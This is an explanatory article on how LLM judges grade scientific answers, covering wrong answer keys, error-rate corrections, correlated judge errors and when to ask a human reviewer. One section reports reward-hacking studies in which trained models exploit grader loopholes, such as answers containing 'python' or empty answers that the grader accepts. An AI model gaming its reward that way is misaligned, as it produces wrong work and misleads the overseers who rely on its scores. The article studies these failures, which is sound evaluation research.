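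The errors in RealMath-Eval that Gemini described in its own comments are a matter of grading policy, as is the rejection of 9.361 yards, so the obvious remedy is to write the policy down. Mao and colleagues tried three other prompting methods, including a separate verification phase and a vote among several model calls. All three increased the share of marks that were off by two or more, but by their description, none of the prompts stated the experts' rule about credit after a mistake. They also showed the judges two marked answers to the same problem, and Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro still matched the expert's mark less than 40% of the time. Two examples may be too few to convey a policy that the experts apply to many kinds of mistake.

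### When the answer key is wrong

Yeadon and colleagues made their wrong solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying a number by ten. When the judges were given these solutions, mistakes in the key carried over into the grades, and the average error rose to 31.6% of the available marks, much worse than with no solution. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the judges defer to the reference instead of checking the physics. The judges did defer, but partly because their instructions told them to compare each answer with the solution and to mark strictly.

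Real answer keys contain many errors, even in prominent benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, but doesn't say how many had wrong answers rather than faulty questions. If all 147 had wrong answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version.

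Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many fields, has similar problems. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, found that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions had answers that published research contradicts or shows to be misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Hurried checking may be part of the cause. Under the review instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reviewers didn't have to verify an answer if solving the question would take more than five minutes.

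The way the questions were selected probably made this worse. The organisers discarded exact-answer questions that a model got right, because they wanted questions that models find hard. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. (These numbers are invented, but any benchmark that selects for models' failures has this problem.)

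In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They approved 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong. These gains may be somewhat too large because the reviewers used answers from leading models as one source of evidence, so some corrections may have moved the key towards the answers models tend to give.

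A key can also be incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, re-checked the labels in a set of general-knowledge answers and estimated that about 30% of the answers marked wrong were correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Model judges that saw only the key mostly repeated its mistakes. On 26 correct answers that the key had missed, these judges gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. This problem should be less common for science questions with a single numerical answer, but it may be just as common for questions that ask for an explanation or an example.

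Computing the key from data avoids many such mistakes, but the data can still be wrong. Han and colleagues found 13 device records with implausibly high efficiencies, at least seven of them from papers on cells for indoor light. Six of their 755 answers depended on the 13 records, and leaving out those six questions changed kappa by no more than 0.005.

### When verdicts become training reward

Developers also train models by rewarding answers that a grader accepts. The direction of the grader's errors then matters, because training pushes the model towards whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

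Suppose an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If the model gets a share q of its answers right, and the grader has a false acceptance rate A and a false rejection rate R, the average reward is

q(1 − R) + (1 − q)A = A + q(1 − A − R)

If the grader's errors are random and A and R add up to less than 1, a model that is right more often earns more reward. Random errors therefore slow training but don't change its direction. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained with grader error rates of up to 20% scored within one point of a model trained without grader errors.

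Most graders' errors aren't random, though. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right, and its grader accepts 10% of wrong answers (A) and rejects 20% of right ones (R). An ordinary answer then gets an average reward of 0.31. If the grader always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, that kind gets a reward of 1, so training will favour it once the model starts to produce it. Testing the grader beforehand may not reveal this error, because the untrained model might write such an answer only once in a thousand attempts.

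*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that a model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when its grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model didn't exploit this loophole when it worked only half the time. This fits the calculation above, since a model that is right 86% of the time would lose reward by switching. In another experiment, the model discovered the grader's mistakes by itself. Training collapsed in five out of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

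The effect also occurs with graders that researchers intended to be accurate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a small model that was specially trained to check mathematics answers and had done well in ordinary tests. At regular intervals during training, GPT-4o also graded the answers to a sample of 1,000 training questions. After about 450 training steps, the specialist grader's reward diverged from GPT-4o's, which later dropped steeply. The accuracy of the model being trained fell, and the training eventually collapsed. This didn't happen with a rule-based grader or an untrained version of the model grader. So better results on a fixed test set don't guarantee a better training signal.

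*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for science and medicine with two training graders. The stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of reference judges on 92% of verdicts before training. The panel rejected 19% to 28% of the science criteria that this grader newly credited during training. That proportion didn't grow over time, and the grader's reward stayed close to the panel's. Some of these errors would occur even if the model exploited nothing, because a grader's newly credited criteria always include some false acceptances.

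Researchers disagree about how often training creates new exploits. *Wrong the Same Way* describes two accounts. In the first, models mostly keep cheating habits they already had. *Checking the Checkers* reports a case that fits this account, in which the training reward rose by an extra 8.37 points with leaky tests for computer programs, while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. In the second, when a trick works on many questions, they all reinforce it at once because they train the same model. *Wrong the Same Way* found that exploitation increased with the number of questions that shared a trick, and that training a separate copy of the model for each question removed the effect. Both accounts can be right, because a grader's mistakes may or may not share a pattern that a model can learn.

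*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides the most direct comparison, because a program can compute the exact reward for its task. The study compared models trained on the exact reward with models trained using graders that each had one known fault. A grader that was too generous about the reasons a model gave reduced the true reward in every repetition, and a second generous grader reduced it more.

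False rejections can also harm training. In the CompassVerifier experiment described earlier, training with a rule-based program as the grader produced a much weaker model than training with a general judge, probably in part because the program rejected correct answers in unfamiliar forms. But a false rejection earns the model no reward, so training doesn't push the model toward false rejections as it does toward false acceptances.

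Scores from the small judge models in the perovskite study would be especially bad for training other models. Without an answer key, both judges gave their highest scores to the system that answered from memory. Training on those scores would reward a model more for making up a plausible number than for looking one up.

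## Using verdicts that may be wrong

A grader that sometimes makes mistakes can still be useful if we know roughly how often it makes them. Developers use its verdicts to estimate what share of a system's answers are correct, and readers use them to decide whether to rely on a single answer. Both the estimate and the decision depend on the grader's false acceptance and false rejection rates, and both can be badly wrong if those rates were measured on answers unlike the ones being graded.

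### From the reported score to the true one

A grader's reported score S follows the same formula as the average training reward in the previous section, where q is the share of correct answers, R the false rejection rate and A the false acceptance rate:

S = q(1 − R) + (1 − q)A

The solar-cell results of Han and colleagues fit this formula. For Qwen3-8B with neither the key nor retrieved passages, q was 20.4%, R was 22.4% and A was 58.0%. Correct answers should contribute 0.204 × 0.776 = 15.8% to the score and wrong ones 0.796 × 0.580 = 46.2%, for a total of 62.0%. The judge's score was 62.1%, and rounding explains the difference.

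*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy q is below A / (A + R) and understates it when q is above. For Opus 5.5 grading without the key, this threshold is 27%. If its error rates were the same for every system, it would overstate the accuracy of systems below 27% and understate that of systems above it.

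Solving the formula for q gives a correction:

q = (S − A) / (1 − A − R)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it in terms of sensitivity (1 − R) and specificity (1 − A).

For Qwen3-8B the correction gives 0.041 / 0.196, or 21%, which is close to the true 20.4%. This only confirms the algebra, because the error rates come from the same answers as the score. In practice, people measure the error rates on a smaller set of labelled answers, and small inaccuracies in the rates can change the corrected accuracy a lot. Measuring A as 56% instead of 58% would raise it to 28%, and measuring A as 60% would lower it to 12%. Measuring A to within two points would take about 2,300 labelled wrong answers.

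The correction is this sensitive because of its denominator, 1 − A − R, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Dividing by a J of 0.196 makes any error in the numerator about five times as large. For Opus, J is 0.58 without the key and 0.98 with it, so its scores are much safer to correct.

Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of labels. In one of their examples, a judge has an A of 30% and an R of 10%, and they report that about 200 labelled answers make the interval less than 10 points wide. This case is unusually easy because the judge accepts 30% of the answers, exactly its false acceptance rate, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend below that. If the same judge accepted half the answers, their formula would give an interval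 from about 22% to 43% with 200 labels split evenly between correct and wrong answers.

With 200 labels, a developer could also ignore the judge and report the share of answers that people marked correct. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches, assuming an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. If A and R are equal, both must be below about 15% for the corrected score to be more precise than the plain share, even in the most favourable case, when half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test. Opus without the key wouldn't be accurate enough on the solar-cell questions either. By their formula, its corrected score would be about as uncertain as the plain share from fewer than half as many labels.

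### Error rates from the wrong system

A developer comparing several systems would like to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. The solar-cell study shows how badly this can go. Without the key, Opus reported an accuracy of 66.4% for the system that could query the database in SQL, when the true figure was 52.6%. Over all six systems together, Opus had an A of 11.1% and an R of 30.7%. Correcting with these overall rates gives

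(0.664 − 0.111) / (1 − 0.111 − 0.307) = 0.95

The uncorrected score was 14 points too high, and the corrected one is 42 points too high.

The overall rates don't fit the SQL system. Opus accepted 46.6% of the SQL system's wrong answers but only 6% to 11% of those from the systems that retrieved text. Han and colleagues don't give Opus's false rejection rate for the SQL system in this condition, but the formula implies it was about 16%, roughly half the overall rate. So Opus was more likely to accept this system's answers, whether they were right or wrong.

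Correction can also spoil a score that was right by luck. When Opus saw the SQL queries and their results, its errors on this system cancelled out and it reported 52.2%. Correcting this with the overall rates for that condition would change it to 75%. With Qwen3-8B, the corrected score can be impossible. It scored the system that answered from memory at 87% or more, which its overall rates would correct to nearly 150%, although the true accuracy was 4.2%. Readers would know that a score of 150% is wrong, but a score of 95% looks reasonable.

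*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared error rates can also make the worse of two models look like the better one. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often. The next table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row uses PPI++, which the next part explains.

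| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead (true value +4.8) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

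Both judges were much worse at grading answers from Gemma 3 than answers from Qwen 2.5. For Gemma 3, J was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. Using shared rates for both models ignores this difference and magnifies its effect. Using separate rates removes the false confidence, but J is so close to zero that the intervals are too wide to be useful. Even PPI++, which gets the direction right, exaggerates the lead, and each of its two intervals either misses the true value or contains it only at the very bottom.

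Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and the difference in J between models as warning signs, but these can't prove that a correction is safe. In mathematics, for example, the same two models were practically tied, and the difference in J could have been zero with either judge. Shared rates still put Qwen 2.5 ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. Checking the difference in J also requires labelled answers from each model, which removes much of the saving that made shared rates attractive.

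### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids the judge's error rates altogether. People label a random sample of the system's own answers. The judge grades this sample and a much larger set of the system's other answers. The estimate is

human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the large set − judge's score on the sample)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people mark 54% of 200 sampled answers correct, while the judge accepts 70% of the sample and 66% of the large set. The judge accepts too many answers, but its bias is the same in both sets, so it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The four-point difference suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more correct answers than the rest. With λ = 1, as in the original method, the estimate is 54 + (66 − 70) = 50%.

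PPI++ is a refinement that chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as stable as possible. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to correctness, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. That is why PPI++ performed better than the inverted formula in Fiedler's biology test.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, start from the same two sets of answers but estimate the judge's error rates at the same time as the system's accuracy. Each answer in the labelled sample falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

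| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | q(1 − R) | qR |
| Answer is wrong | (1 − q)A | (1 − q)(1 − A) |

For an answer without a human label, only the verdict is available, and the chance of acceptance is the familiar q(1 − R) + (1 − q)A. A program searches for the values of q, A and R that make all the observed counts most probable. (Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate, 1 − q, so their formulas look slightly different.)

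When labels are scarce, this search can produce unrealistic error rates. The "constrained" part of the method limits A and R to ranges computed from the labelled sample. For example, if the judge accepted 10 of 50 wrong answers in the sample, A would have to lie between about 15% and 28%. These ranges are 75% intervals, so they sometimes exclude the true rate and bias the estimate a little, but they also make it vary less from one sample to the next.

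Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately, because the judge's error rates may vary with its confidence. This reduced the error by up to about 30% when there were few labels. None of the tests used scientific questions. The paper's theory also doesn't cover ranges computed from the same labels as the estimate.

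The methods need different labelled samples. To invert the formula, a developer needs enough correct answers to measure R and enough wrong ones to measure A. The proportion of correct answers doesn't have to match the test, and the answers can come from another system, but only if the judge errs equally often on both systems. Prediction-powered inference and constrained likelihood need a random sample of answers from the system under test, so each new system needs new labels. All these methods treat the human labels as correct.

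With any method, a poor judge's verdicts add little precision. Shen and colleagues give a formula, which also applies to PPI++, for the gain in precision from a large supply of verdicts. By this formula, 200 labelled solar-cell answers combined with Opus's verdicts without the key would give about the same precision as 290 labelled answers alone. With Qwen3-8B's verdicts, the equivalent would be about 205, so labelling five more answers would be simpler.

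### What acceptance says about one answer

A reader with a single answer needs the probability that it is correct, given that the grader accepted it. Bayes' rule gives this as the share of accepted answers that are correct:

q(1 − R) / [q(1 − R) + (1 − q)A]

Before grading, a solar-cell answer had a 20.4% chance of being correct. The table shows the chance after a verdict:

| Judge | Correct if accepted (%) | Correct if rejected (%) |
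|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, question and answer only | 26 | 12 |
| Opus 5.5, question and answer only | 62 | 8 |
| Opus 5.5, retrieved material | 66 | 9 |
| Opus 5.5, key | over 99 | under 1 |

When Qwen3-8B accepts an answer, that means very little, because it also accepts most wrong answers. When Opus rejects one, that is informative even without the answer key, but mainly because most of these answers were wrong.

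The rule is easier to apply with odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Acceptance multiplies the odds by (1 − R)/A, which is about 1.3 for Qwen3-8B and 6.2 for Opus without the key. If nine in ten of a system's answers are correct, the odds are 9 to 1. Acceptance by Opus would raise them to 56 to 1, a 98% chance that the answer is correct.

That calculation assumes that Opus errs as often on the better system's answers, which may not be true. For the SQL system, Opus's overall error rates would give an accepted answer an 87% chance of being correct. Using Opus's error rates on that system's answers, the chance is 67%, only 14 points higher than before the verdict.

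### Judges that are wrong in the same places

A second judge helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first judge is Opus without the key, and the second has the same error rates but errs independently. A solar-cell answer that the first judge accepts has a 62% chance of being correct, which rises to 91% if the second also accepts it. If the second judge instead repeats most of the first one's mistakes, confirming 86% of the wrong answers the first accepted and 95% of the correct ones, the chance rises only to 64%.

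The evidence suggests that judges often share their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. Because the two kinds of judge work so differently, one might expect them to fail on different items. All five graded the same 5,003 items from seven benchmarks with human labels.

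On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its mistake. If the judges' errors had been independent, 50.3% would have. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive judges from the same three companies repeated the errors too.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested cascades, in which a decision model keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to a judge. Even with the best possible confidence thresholds, which they could find only by using the human labels, no cascade with the inexpensive judges beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points. Cascades save money, though, because the judges cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models.

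Some of this agreement may not be error. Most of the benchmarks involve rating essays, dialogues or chatbot replies, and most of the graders gave lower ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, which every grader would miss in the same way. Only one of the nine sets of items involved science, a set of chemistry answers on which the five graders' accuracy ranged from 76% to 81%. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to formulas and numbers, but there is no good reason to assume that graders err independently on those.

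For a scientific answer, adding a different kind of evidence makes more sense than adding another judge. Two judges may both use the wrong formula for hoop stress in a thin cylinder, pr/(2t) instead of pr/t. A short derivation, a measurement or a simulation doesn't depend on either judge recalling the formula correctly. Different methods can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty input, such as a wrong answer key.

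### When to ask a person

Whether a human review is worthwhile depends on the chance that the answer is wrong and on the harm it would do. Let w be the chance that the answer is wrong after all the automatic checks, H the cost of acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of a review, and d the chance that the reviewer catches an error. A review saves w × d × H on average, so it pays when

w > c / (d × H)

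Suppose a wrong solar-cell figure would waste $50 of work, a review costs $20, and a reviewer catches 90% of errors. A review pays if the chance of error is above 44%. An answer that Opus accepted without the key has a 38% chance of being wrong, so the reader can use it as it is. One that Qwen3-8B accepted has a 74% chance of being wrong, so it needs a review.

For the pressure vessel, suppose a review costs $200 and a failure would cost $1 million. Review is then worthwhile if the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds about 0.02%, or one in 4,500. Opus with the key was the most reliable judge in the solar-cell study, and about one in 250 of the answers it accepted was wrong. At that rate, an engineer should review every such answer, even if it passes the automatic checks.

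*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) provides evidence against saving effort by reviewing only the answers to problems that the model rates as hard. Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that looked useful. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, yet on average the models rated the problems that contained it as easier. Accuracy fell most on the problems they considered easy.

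Asking the same model again wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Over five attempts, the models' answers were about as stable with the passage as without it, and models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer. These were economics problems, but engineering questions often include irrelevant details too, such as the type of gas in a vessel when only its pressure matters.

### Risky wording and factual errors

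Another way to choose answers for review is to look for risky content, such as an instruction to stop taking a medicine. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scores medical answers this way. The program looks for phrases in six categories, including treatment instructions, doses and advice on whether to seek urgent care. Each phrase has a weight for its potential harm, and the score is

sum of the weights / (1 + log(1 + length of the answer))

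The score doesn't measure whether the advice is correct. Dividing by the length also gives a dangerous instruction a lower score in a longer answer, although it would harm a patient who followed it just as much. With natural logarithms, the same instruction scores about a quarter less in an answer of 300 tokens than in one of 50.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) replaces the weights with three judges, who rate the severity of each category from 0 to 5. The overall risk is the highest severity in any category. Adding the ratings would make little sense because they only rank the harm. Five harmless suggestions rated 1 are not equivalent to one piece of catastrophic advice rated 5, such as "stop your insulin".

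This second study also compares risk with factual error, using six small models' answers to 50 questions from patients. Doctors had listed the claims that a good answer to each question must contain. Across the 300 answers, the rank correlation between risky language and factual error was −0.065, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.05. So the answers that sounded most dangerous were wrong about as often as the others.

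The evidence for this is weaker than the narrow interval suggests. A small language model measured factual error by checking which of the doctors' claims each answer supported. An answer that left out a required claim counted as partly wrong even if everything in it was true, but a false statement on another topic didn't count as an error. The judges also disagreed widely about two of the six risk categories (mentions of high-alert medicines and overconfident statements). Noisy measurements like these push a correlation towards zero, so any real link could be stronger than the data show.

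If the result holds, an evaluator has to estimate the chance of error and the harm separately, as the review rule does. Suppose one system makes ten errors in 100 answers, each costing $50, and another makes five, of which four cost $50 and one costs $100,000. The second system is more accurate, yet its errors cost about 200 times as much in total. Risky wording can help an evaluator estimate the harm, but it is a poor guide to the chance of error. An evaluator who relies on wording alone can also miss dangerous answers in engineering. For example, "The vessel is safe" is the most harmful sentence in the vessel answer, but nothing in its wording signals danger.

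### Checking the vessel answer

For the vessel answer, a sensible order starts with the cheap mechanical checks and ends with the engineer:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Do pr/(2t) and stress have the same dimension? | Yes |
| 2. Does the formula give 50 MPa with these numbers? | Yes |
| 3. Do the cited papers exist? | One does, and a search finds no record of the other |
| 4. Does the existing paper support the formula? | No, it doesn't address internal pressure |
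| 5. Is pr/(2t) the largest stress in the wall? | No, the hoop stress is pr/t, or 100 MPa |
| 6. Does an engineer agree? | Yes, the vessel is unsafe |

If the aim is to stop at the first serious fault, the order of the checks should depend on how likely each is to find one relative to its cost. A unit check comes first because it costs almost nothing, even though it rarely finds a fault. An engineer's review finds many more faults but costs far more per answer.

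Passing the unit and arithmetic checks should barely raise a reader's confidence in an answer. Suppose, with invented rates, that 80% of the answers being checked are correct. The unit check passes 99% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones, and the arithmetic check passes 99% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. If the checks err independently, an answer that passes both has an 84% chance of being correct. Suppose also that 5% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones cite a reference that is missing from the databases. If a search then fails to find the answer's reference, the chance falls to 56%.

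The missing reference is a reason for suspicion, but neither it nor the irrelevant paper in step 4 shows whether the vessel is safe. The grader should therefore record both faults and continue.

Step 5 finds the error that matters. The grader can repeat the force balance from the first section, or search a handbook with a query that doesn't mention pr/(2t), and then use a symbolic check to compare the resulting formula with the one in the answer.

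An answer that fails step 5 should go back to the model or to the engineer with the derivation attached, so nobody has to redo it. An answer that passes all five automatic checks still needs step 6, because no combination of these checks is likely to reduce the chance of error to one in 4,500.
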